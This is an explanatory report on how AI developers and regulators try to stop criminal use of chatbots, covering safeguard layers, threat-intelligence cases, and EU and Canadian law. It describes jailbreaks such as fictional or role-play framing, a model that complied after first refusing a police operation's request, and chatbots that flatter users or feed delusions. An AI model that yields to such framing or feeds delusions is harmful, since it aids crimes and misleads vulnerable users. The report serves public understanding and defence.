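# Security obligations of AI developers: protecting chatbots against criminal use

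## What AI developers are asked to prevent, and why the demands have grown

A general chatbot is a program that answers whatever a person types, from a homework question to a request for working computer code. The best known is ChatGPT, run by the American company OpenAI. Others include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Criminals also use these products, and prosecutors, state attorneys general, legislators and the families of people who died are pressing the companies to stop them. The problem is usually called misuse, which means using an AI model to commit, plan or prepare a crime or other serious harm. Some duties to prevent misuse are already law, some are the companies' own promises, and many are still only demands.

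### One product for every kind of user

A chatbot runs on a model, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust those numbers until the model gives useful answers. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A company therefore has good reason to build one model and offer it to everybody. Nearly a billion people were using general-purpose AI when the assessment came out in February 2026.

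The skills that make a model useful to lawful users also make it useful to criminals. A model that writes ordinary software can help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers can help someone plan an attack. In one competition that experts cite, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks largely on its own) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A security engineer would use such a list to repair the flaws, while an intruder would use it to break in, and both may type the same request. Requests that serve lawful and criminal purposes equally well are called dual-use, and most of the hard decisions about safeguards concern them.

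Fraud takes less skill. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts whose users posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). These users combined ChatGPT with other tools, such as social media accounts. People routinely ask chatbots to write warm messages and formal letters, and the request alone may not show that the text will be sent to a fraud victim.

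### Two meanings of "security"

AI companies use the word "security" to mean both protecting a model's weights from theft and preventing users from doing harm with the model. Anthropic's safety policy separates the two, with a "security standard" for the weights and a "deployment standard" for use. Other statements combine them. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk and listed restricted user access alongside hardened infrastructure and monitoring of data leaving its network, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags 'High' Cyber Risk as State AGs Warn Industry*.

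Prosecutors and victims are concerned with what users do, but the theft of a model's weights is also relevant because it would undo nearly every protection against misuse at once. A thief can run the model on his own machines, where the developer can't monitor him or close his account, and can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests.

### The layers of safeguard

Every known safeguard fails some of the time, so developers stack several, an approach they call defence in depth. A chatbot that runs on its developer's computers may have all of these:

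- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests or to answer them safely.
- Classifiers are separate programs that score a request or an answer for harm and can flag or block it, while probes are small, cheap detectors that look for the same danger in the model's internal activity instead of its text.
- Account controls settle who may use which capability, through bans, age settings and checks on a user's identity or purpose.
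- Monitoring looks for signs of danger across a user's conversations, usually with software first and human reviewers afterwards.
- Police referral is a company's report to law enforcement about a user it thinks may hurt someone.

OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) explains how the company's layers of protection connect. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence. Automated systems search for conversations that the training did not catch, and trained staff read the flagged ones in context, since a message that looks harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern. Staff can then dismiss the flag or ban the user, who may appeal. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases further and notifies the police if the danger seems imminent and credible.

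People who want forbidden help look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. Refusals alone would therefore not stop a patient attacker, so companies have a practical reason to monitor accounts as well as answers.

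Most of these layers work only on a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's or a provider's computers. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Researchers and smaller firms benefit a lot from such models, but the developer cannot recall one after its release or see what people do with it. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily, and in practice the download includes only those trained into the model. The November 2025 update placed open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem, therefore asks for worst-case tests in which testers deliberately retrain a model to be harmful.

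### Who presses the companies, and with what powers

Victims' families can sue for damages, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over chat logs and internal documents. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025 after her son killed her and then himself. The estate alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to his delusions.

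Local prosecutors bring criminal charges and can seek court orders against property that criminals use. Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced the seizure of websites that carried AI-made fakes of celebrities, according to CBS News' *Manhattan district attorney announces AI crackdown with seizure of deepfake websites*. State attorneys general have a wider reach over companies because they enforce consumer protection laws and can demand documents before deciding whether to sue. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety in June 2026, while it was preparing to go public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). An investigation at that stage can hurt a company well before any court rules.

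Legislators can turn demands into legal duties enforceable by penalties. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of facilitating the shooting at Florida State University, wants a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes.

Campaign groups and the public have no such powers, and they work mostly by supplying evidence and embarrassing developers. When the attorneys general listed ten kinds of disturbing conversation between chatbots and children in December 2025, they took eight from research by one campaign group, ParentsTogether Action. Users can report dangerous content, switch to another product or complain to the officials they elect. Journalists also criticize developers publicly, as Harrison Dupré did in *Too Little,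 Too Late*, which mocked OpenAI's April post within a day of its publication.

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general told chatbot companies that social media had harmed children partly because government watchdogs had acted too slowly, and added "Lesson learned", 404 Media reported. The discussion then widened from unsuitable conversations with children to suicide and murder, after families and officials linked deaths to chatbots.

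### The attorneys general's letter of December 2025

A larger set of demands followed on 9 December 2025, when 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 companies. Officials from Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the group, which asked for commitments by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

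The Attorneys General (2025) wrote mainly about children and about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning answers that flatter users or feed their false beliefs, but their legal argument also covers crime. They pointed out that state laws require companies to warn of risks, keep defective products off the market and avoid deceptive practices. They added that encouraging someone to commit a crime is itself a crime in many states, and that developers might be held responsible for what their chatbots tell users.

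The attorneys general made 16 demands. Several resemble the rules for physical products: safety tests before release, independent audits, permanent warnings on the screen, and procedures for recalling a chatbot whose dangerous outputs the company cannot stop. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but the recall demand has no practical meaning for an open-weight model. Other demands concern management, such as naming the executives responsible and keeping safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. The fifteenth comes closest to crime prevention. It calls for each company to decide whether and when it will report threats of violence, illegal drug use and self-harm to mental health professionals, police and parents, and to publish a clear protocol.

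### The prosecutors' letter of December 2026

A year later, on 3 December 2026, a coalition of local prosecutors made further demands in letters to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snap, X and Character.AI. The coalition, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, is led by Bragg and Zach Klein, the city attorney of Columbus, Ohio. Twenty-one prosecutors signed, including all five district attorneys of New York City and the chief prosecutors of Denver and Seattle, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). In June the coalition had written to three makers of 3D printers, urging them to build machines that block the printing of guns, according to its *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026).

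The prosecutors called the use of chatbots to facilitate shootings a "growing threat". They gave three examples: a 14-year-old Florida boy who shot himself in 2024 after discussing suicide with a Character.AI chatbot, a suicide in Texas, and the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, after which OpenAI disclosed that it had earlier banned an account linked to the attacker without telling the police. The prosecutors argued that chatbots tend to mirror what users type and so can confirm a user's impulse to kill. The three cases show that the companies' safeguards let very dangerous conversations continue, but not how often chatbots confirm such impulses or whether the deaths would have occurred without a chatbot.

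The coalition asked for five "commonsense safeguards". It wants chatbots to withhold information that could aid gun violence, such as how to modify a firearm illegally, buy one without a background check or build one that police cannot trace. If a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should switch to a "crisis protocol" and stay in it, even if the user reframes the conversation or calls it role play. People should review high-risk conversations about firearms, and the company should refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. Each company should also publish its firearms policies in one place and audit them for the life of the service.

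Blocking sounds like the simplest of these demands, and for untraceable guns it may be. The question about background checks is harder, since many US states allow private sales without one and the person asking may be a lawful buyer. The lasting crisis protocol addresses a real weakness, because fictional framing is a common jailbreak. But a harmless user whom the system wrongly flags, such as a crime novelist, could not correct the mistake by explaining it to the chatbot. Human review and police referral require a hosted service. DeepSeek, one of the ten recipients, publishes its models' weights, so it could do everything the prosecutors ask on its own site without affecting downloaded copies.

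The prosecutors' sharpest criticism was that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI had written in April that it does notify police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". These statements can both be true, because OpenAI describes a practice in which its own staff judge each case by flexible criteria, while a mandatory policy would remove much of that judgement. A stated plan is also a lower threshold than an imminent danger. The company has reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026 without any breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell what threshold it applies in practice. The prosecutors also objected that OpenAI's rules on weapons mention only "weapons development, procurement, or use" and do not specifically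 mention firearms.

The letters have no legal force. The local news report *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026) notes that the coalition is seeking meetings for now. But at least seven of the ten recipients had also received the attorneys general's letter a year earlier, which asked them to publish a rule about police reports. The coalition is now asking them to make the reports.

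### Pressures in the other direction

Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about guns, poisons or software flaws has a lawful reason, and each new restriction makes the chatbot less useful to them. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, which affects historians and reporters. Teenagers also face tighter limits on firearms, even when a question "appears harmless" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*), so a sixteen-year-old who hunts with her family will get a worse answer. Restrictions also affect free expression, because people discuss violence in fiction, history and politics, and a filter that cannot distinguish discussion from planning will suppress some of that discussion.

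Of the demands on developers, monitoring and police referral conflict most with privacy, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. OpenAI said in its 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". The attorneys general later asked for a protocol that covers those cases. Governments can also obtain stored conversations. They made 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 620 for other data, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. A company that records more in order to catch criminals also holds more data about its other users.

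Safeguards also cost money, because filters use extra computing power and human reviewers must be paid. Competition makes this expense harder to bear, since a company that checks and refuses more than its rivals may lose customers to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk, and the attorneys general made the same complaint about the industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things. They wrote to ten companies at once, which weakened the excuse that a careful company would only lose business to a careless one. However, their letters don't address users who leave all ten companies' chatbots for an open-weight model on a home computer.

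## Finding out how criminals use chatbots

The prosecutors who wrote to ten chatbot companies in December 2026 supported their demands with three cases. To decide which crimes to guard against first, a developer needs to know about far more criminal use than this, and it can find out because users send their requests to its computers. OpenAI and Anthropic employ investigators who read the conversations of suspected criminals, ban their accounts and publish reports about them. Much of what the public knows about criminal use of chatbots comes from these reports.

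### From one flag to a network of accounts

According to Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators learn of suspicious activity from automated detection tools, colleagues who enforce its rules, outside partners and public sources. They review what the user did, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the company's filters. They also share some findings with governments and other companies.

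A flagged request may lead investigators to other misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes a case from that May in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Investigators kept looking because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, but they did not establish what the research was for. Jacob Klein, who leads the team, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn it into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

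Developers also get leads from outsiders. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the first tip about a fraud network in Cambodia, according to IT之家's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), a Chinese news report. Researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner led Anthropic to a user producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Developers need such tips because they see only part of a crime. Anthropic can often see a propaganda campaign while its organisers are planning it, but not once they publish, which is when a social media company begins to see it.

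Investigators then try to establish who the users are, often from small clues. One group of ChatGPT users wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. In its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI concluded that they were probably in mainland China, since they typed in the simplified characters used there and worked mainland office hours. Some workers in a Cambodian fraud operation even gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Identifying users lets a developer ban a whole group instead of one account at a time, and look for the same people when they return under new names.

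Finally, the company groups its cases by type of harm. Anthropic uses seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and Anthropic counts it as misuse when a rival does it covertly and on a large scale. Unlike the other six, distillation harms Anthropic first, although the company argues that the copies lack its safeguards and so could harm others too. OpenAI also divides fraud into three stages that recur whatever story the fraudster tells: making contact (the "ping"), stirring up emotion (the "zing") and extracting the money (the "sting").

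### A year of banned accounts

Case reports show what some criminals did, but not how common each kind of activity is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to measure this in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Anthropic banned more accounts than these in that period, but the study included only those with enough detail to analyse. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that computer intruders use, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

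The study's best-known figure is 67.3%, the share of accounts (560) that used Claude to develop malware. Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), describes it more broadly as the share that used AI to prepare for a cyberattack, "such as writing malware". A slightly wider category in the full study, the development of any attack capability, has 574 accounts, or 69%. Neither figure covers all kinds of preparation, such as scouting a target. It is therefore safest to say that two thirds of these banned users sought help with malware. The percentage doesn't show how many of them produced working malware or used it on anyone.

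Far fewer users used Claude in the later stages of an attack. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 100. The score adds together the threat the user poses, the help the model gave, and the actual or possible damage.

Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, and concluded that attackers were using AI for more dangerous work. The techniques shifted in the same direction. Searches for valid accounts inside a network became 8.9% more frequent, while phishing, the use of deceptive messages to gain access, fell by 8.6%.

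Better detection may have contributed to the rise, as the paper acknowledges. If criminals had behaved identically all year while Anthropic became better at noticing activity inside victims' networks, the medium-risk share would still have gone up. The risk score also draws on the company's classifiers, so a change in them could affect both which accounts enter the study and how those accounts score. However, the median account used 16 techniques in both halves, so investigators were probably not just recording more about each user. Still, these figures are shares of a selected group, so they can't show that the number of dangerous users grew by two thirds, let alone that cybercrime did.

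### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These operations used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models. It warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse", because it picked the most notable and novel ones.

A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people whose messages Claude wrote, but advertised the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 of these personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep talking. The studio also hired real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make the video calls that Claude could not. Claude almost never refused, because the instructions looked like ordinary role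 play and neither the payments nor the deception was visible in a single conversation.

In the second case, one French-speaking political activist used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that he broke into at least 14. He combined the data he stole with data from earlier breaches to build a search engine where anyone could enter a name and look up people linked to a political movement. He ran the whole campaign on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so he paid for none of the computing.

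OpenAI's cases from the same year include more ordinary fraud. The fake dating agency that it banned in February advertised to Indonesian men who liked golf and yachts, then passed them from a chatbot to human operators who demanded ever larger payments. OpenAI estimated that the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The fake law firms charged advance fees to recover money for people whom other fraudsters had already robbed. The FBI had confirmed this scheme independently of OpenAI in a 2025 public alert, which warned that it preyed on the elderly.

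Later in the summer OpenAI banned accounts in Poipet, a Cambodian border town, whose users ran romance, investment and fake-police frauds, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Some of the conversations concerned human trafficking and forced criminal work, IT之家 reported, so some of the users may have been victims themselves.

Influence campaigns use deception for political ends and are not crimes in every country. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI banned pro-Russian accounts that promoted a think tank with wrongly attributed research. Two larger cases, named "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, followed on 8 October. Bogus Bylines, from Iran, used seven invented Western journalists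 and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

"Dark Clark" was a Russian operation behind a supposed research centre in Latin America. OpenAI rated it Category 5 on a six-step scale of how far a campaign spreads, the highest rating of any campaign it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to fake some leaked documents, but local employees who apparently knew nothing of the Russian connection produced much of the centre's published research, as Antoniuk (2026) explained in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. ChatGPT therefore contributed rather little to the campaign's success.

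### Uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the additional harm a person can do with a model, compared with the other means available. If a fraudster can hold 20 conversations a day in a foreign language with free translation software and 25 with a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift is five conversations a day, even though it wrote all 25.

The fraudsters behind the fake law firms were in roughly this position. They used ChatGPT most often to translate, which other software can also do. ChatGPT gave them an added benefit because they could ask for a reply in American English or in the style of a lawyer, which makes a fraud more convincing. But they already knew how to choose victims, win their trust and take their money.

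A chatbot helps a criminal much more when it supplies a skill he lacked. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who obtained remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences to earn money for their government's weapons programmes. Earlier workers in such schemes had needed long technical training. The new ones seemed unable to write basic code or a professional message without Claude, which took the place of that training. But if a rival chatbot or an open-weight model could have done the job nearly as well, Claude in particular provided little uplift, even though chatbots in general provided a lot.

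By this standard, few of the 2026 cases involve a crime that nobody could commit before. Anthropic wrote that none of the cyber operations used a technique wholly new to defenders, and that the change was in the cost of labour. Klein similarly told Axios that AI made state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, The Next Web reported. A weapons group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers for a guided rocket, but it already had the hardware and relevant expertise, and its test flight appears to have failed.

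The clearest cases of new ability concern individuals and small groups. The French-speaking activist did alone what Anthropic thinks would have required a skilled team a year earlier. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and these cases show plenty of speed and scale. How much these people could have managed without Claude remains uncertain. Anthropic's investigators estimated it from experience, because no one could run the same attack both with and without the model.

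Retellings can also make the offenders seem less skilled than they were. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributed a Chinese programme for discovering software flaws to two undergraduates. The original report describes a larger group in which two members were students. One of them was not a beginner, since he had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, though Claude surely helped him work faster.

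Losing access to one chatbot may change little for a well-staffed organisation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. He later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. His organisation appeared to have hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

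Whether chatbots give criminals new abilities or only make existing crimes cheaper matters less to the victims. If attacking a small company or keeping up a false romance costs almost nothing, criminals will target people who were not worth the trouble before. Running the dating apps took no unusual skill, but without chatbots the operators would have needed a large paid staff to write messages for 4,700 personas.

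### Gaps in the evidence

All of these findings come from users whom a company caught. The French-speaking activist mixed his traffic with that of the keys' rightful owners and continued for a month. Some of the scientists who reached Claude through the covert platform used a service that stores no conversations, so investigators had little to read. Other users may never be detected. This also limits what one can conclude from the near absence of Fable and Mythos from Anthropic's September report. The company credits strong safeguards, which is plausible, but users who escaped detection would also be missing from the report.

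Criminals' own accounts are not reliable either. OpenAI based its estimates of losses at the fake dating agency mainly on what the fraudsters typed, and it could not verify them. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to update their bosses. Employees have good reason to exaggerate in such updates. The reach of a campaign is somewhat easier to check, since investigators can look for the articles and broadcasts.

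A threat report also advertises the vigilance of the company that writes it, and may serve that company's commercial or political aims. Anthropic devotes a long section to Chinese rivals that it accuses of copying Claude. OpenAI exposed a set of accounts, probably from China, that spread claims that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Those accounts may well have been a covert campaign, but OpenAI has a direct stake in the debate over data centres. But the reports also include embarrassing admissions. Anthropic disclosed that Claude refused to help one Chinese police operation and then complied when the user asked again, and that in another case it helped across many sessions without any intervention.

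Some of Anthropic's cases have independent confirmation. Besides the FBI's alert about the fake law firms, Microsoft published its own account of a hotel Wi-Fi attack that appears in Anthropic's September report. CyberScoop noted that American security agencies also accused Chinese companies of distillation in the same week. For most cases, though, the press has only Anthropic's figures to repeat.

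Changes in method make it hard to compare one year with another. Anthropic added conventional weapons as a category in 2026, perhaps because users had begun to seek such help, because investigators had begun to look for it, or both. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that offenders were adding AI to their existing tools rather than developing new methods based on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). Less than a year later Anthropic found that AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in its report. Models improved a great deal in between, but the two companies also have different products, and Anthropic chose its cases for their novelty. The trend towards heavier reliance on AI is probably real, but nobody can yet measure it reliably.

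### Ranking the threats

A developer must rank threats because its staff is limited and every filter inconveniences some lawful users. The most important factors are how much harm one successful crime does (severity), how often people attempt it (frequency), and how much the model helps them (uplift). The ratings below are rough judgements based on the published cases.

| Crime | Severity | Frequency | Uplift |
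|---|---|---|---|
| Romance and investment fraud | Moderate: often thousands of dollars per victim | High: one network reached 25,000 people in two weeks | Low for each message, high for the number of victims a group can handle |
| Data theft and extortion | High: one breach can expose millions of people's records | Fairly high: 832 accounts in a study of cyber misuse that covered only some of those banned | High for individuals and small groups |
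| Development of a biological weapon | Extreme: possibly mass death | Very low: five ambiguous cases and no proven intent to harm | Small in one case with older models, uncertain with newer ones |

The ranking of accounts depends on how the developer combines their scores. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a single zero makes the total zero, but Guru and colleagues add theirs. For example, a developer might score two accounts from 0 to 10 on the user's threat, the model's help and the damage. The first user has written dangerous malware but has no known victim, and the account scores 9, 8 and 0. The second account scores 4 on all three. Multiplication gives totals of 0 and 64, which puts the second account first. Addition gives 17 and 12, which puts the malware writer first. Addition suits a developer that wants to step in before anyone is harmed. But a high total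 does not mean that an attack is likely to succeed, and scores for single accounts leave out frequency, which the developer has to track separately.

If developers divided their effort by frequency alone, most of it would go to fraud, which probably hurts more people than the other two crimes in the table. Anthropic nevertheless put some of its strictest filters on biology, though it has no proof that any user was building a weapon. Its reason is that its older models clearly could not give an expert dangerous help, and it can no longer be sure of that with the newer ones. One researcher planning work on a dangerous strain of bird flu got mostly clerical help, because the filters on the better models had limited him to the weakest ones. The policy is defensible, since a fraud victim may recover some money but an epidemic can't be undone. However, much of the burden falls on lawful scientists.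 When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

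## Working out which laws and commitments apply

A developer that has decided which crimes matter most must also find out what the law requires it to do about them. Legislators have written few rules with criminal users of chatbots in mind. The relevant obligations come from laws on AI, online safety and child protection, and they take four forms:

- A ban on particular outputs forbids a system to produce something specific, such as a fake nude of a real person.
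- A duty to manage risk obliges a company to assess the harm its product may do and to take measures against it.
- A duty to publish and report obliges a company to disclose its safeguards and its failures.
- A voluntary promise is a commitment that no law compels, and the company can usually withdraw it.

One law may contain several of these. Developers are also subject to general law on negligence and defective products, which courts apply after a crime has happened.

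### Bans on particular outputs

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The European Union's AI Act has banned them since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Legislators added the ban in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

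*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of the ban, which covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Edits that neither expose more of the body nor alter a sexual act remain legal, so an app may still brighten a beach photograph.

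The ban covers apps made for this purpose, but it can also cover a general chatbot with an image generator, even if its maker never wanted it to produce nudes. A company also breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its system without altering it much, and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that it sees or hears about. An organisation that uses someone else's system breaks the law only if it uses the system to make such material.

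The amending law's introductory recitals discuss suitable safeguards, including filtered training data, refusal training, and classifiers on both requests and answers, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss. Developers will have to wait for more detailed advice. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, more than a month after the ban began, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

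The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky notes that large companies face the higher figure and small ones the lower. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €1.4 million, while a company with €10 billion could pay €700 million. National authorities enforce the ban, together with the Commission's AI Office when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model.

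A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but fines work best against companies with offices, assets and a reputation to lose, and the operators of such sites may have none of these in Europe. The ban will probably change the big chatbots' image filters sooner than it closes the sites that prompted it.

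On the same date, the duty to mark output as AI-made in a form that software can read began to apply to companies whose generators were already on the EU market before August 2026, too. A mark can help a social media company recognise a fake, though it doesn't stop anyone from making one. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### Europe's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. It binds companies that offer these models in the EU, wherever they are based, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

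The developer of such a model must test it, including by having testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The AI Office enforces these duties. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act describes these duties in a few lines, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains them at length. Companies can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

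That chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. The developer must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and explain how it will stay below that level. If it suspects that its model contributed to someone's death, it must tell the AI Office within ten days. Ordinary fraud is not on the list, although it is the most common crime in the companies' own threat reports. The European duties therefore address the rare, catastrophic risks in a developer's ranking better than the frequent ones.

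### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government has proposed duties specifically for chatbots. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced on 10 June, would create a Digital Safety Commission to supervise social media and chatbot services. Chatbot operators would have a "duty to act responsibly", which consists of a list of tasks.

The bill would cover publicly available chatbots that give human-like answers and can simulate a lasting relationship with a user. ChatGPT and its main rivals would probably qualify, because the test is how people can use a service, not how its maker advertises it. A chatbot would also need a minimum number of users, which the government would set later, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary. The government could also add smaller services that pose a significant risk. The duties would fall on whoever operates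 the service. For the dating apps that Anthropic found running on Claude, the operator would probably have been the studio, not Anthropic.

Operators would need "adequate" measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates any of seven kinds of harmful content: intimate images shared without consent, sexual abuse of children, encouragement of self-harm among children, bullying of children, hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorism. This part of the bill does not cover fraud or malware, so a company could comply with it even if its chatbot helped fraudsters. It covers instructions for building an untraceable gun only if the answer also encourages violence or assists terrorism.

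The bill's crisis rule is more specific. It applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or do something that could kill or seriously injure somebody. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets the user talk to a human. Unlike the lasting crisis protocol that the American prosecutors want, Bill C-34 requires only this interruption, although later regulations could add more. While a person in despair may well call the service, someone who has decided to kill can ignore the referral.

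The bill would also require the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator should notify the RCMP, Canada's national police force, about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury to another person. This threshold appears lower than the "imminent and credible risk" that OpenAI uses. However, the guidelines would only be advice, and the bill does not require operators to notify the police.

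It does require disclosure. Each operator would file a digital safety plan that gives its criteria for contacting the police, the number of times it did so and the agencies it contacted. The public version would leave out the circumstances of each case, but Canadians could still compare companies' criteria, which they can't do from OpenAI's total number of referrals alone.

The bill would not require operators to search their services for harmful content. A chatbot must process every message to answer it, so it can follow the crisis rule without a separate search. But the bill would not require a company to look for patterns across a user's conversations, which is one way OpenAI finds dangerous users now.

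A company that broke these duties could face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each further day the breach continued would count as a separate violation. Defying or misleading the Commission would be an offence, with a maximum fine of C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue. A company would have a defence if it could show that it took proper care to prevent the breach (due diligence).

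The word "adequate" is the bill's weakest point. For social media, the House of Commons of Canada text lists what the Commission must consider, including how well the measures work, how large the service is and what its operator can afford, but it has no such list for the chatbot duties. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the blogger arcanistzed calls for clearer criteria, and this difference supports the complaint.

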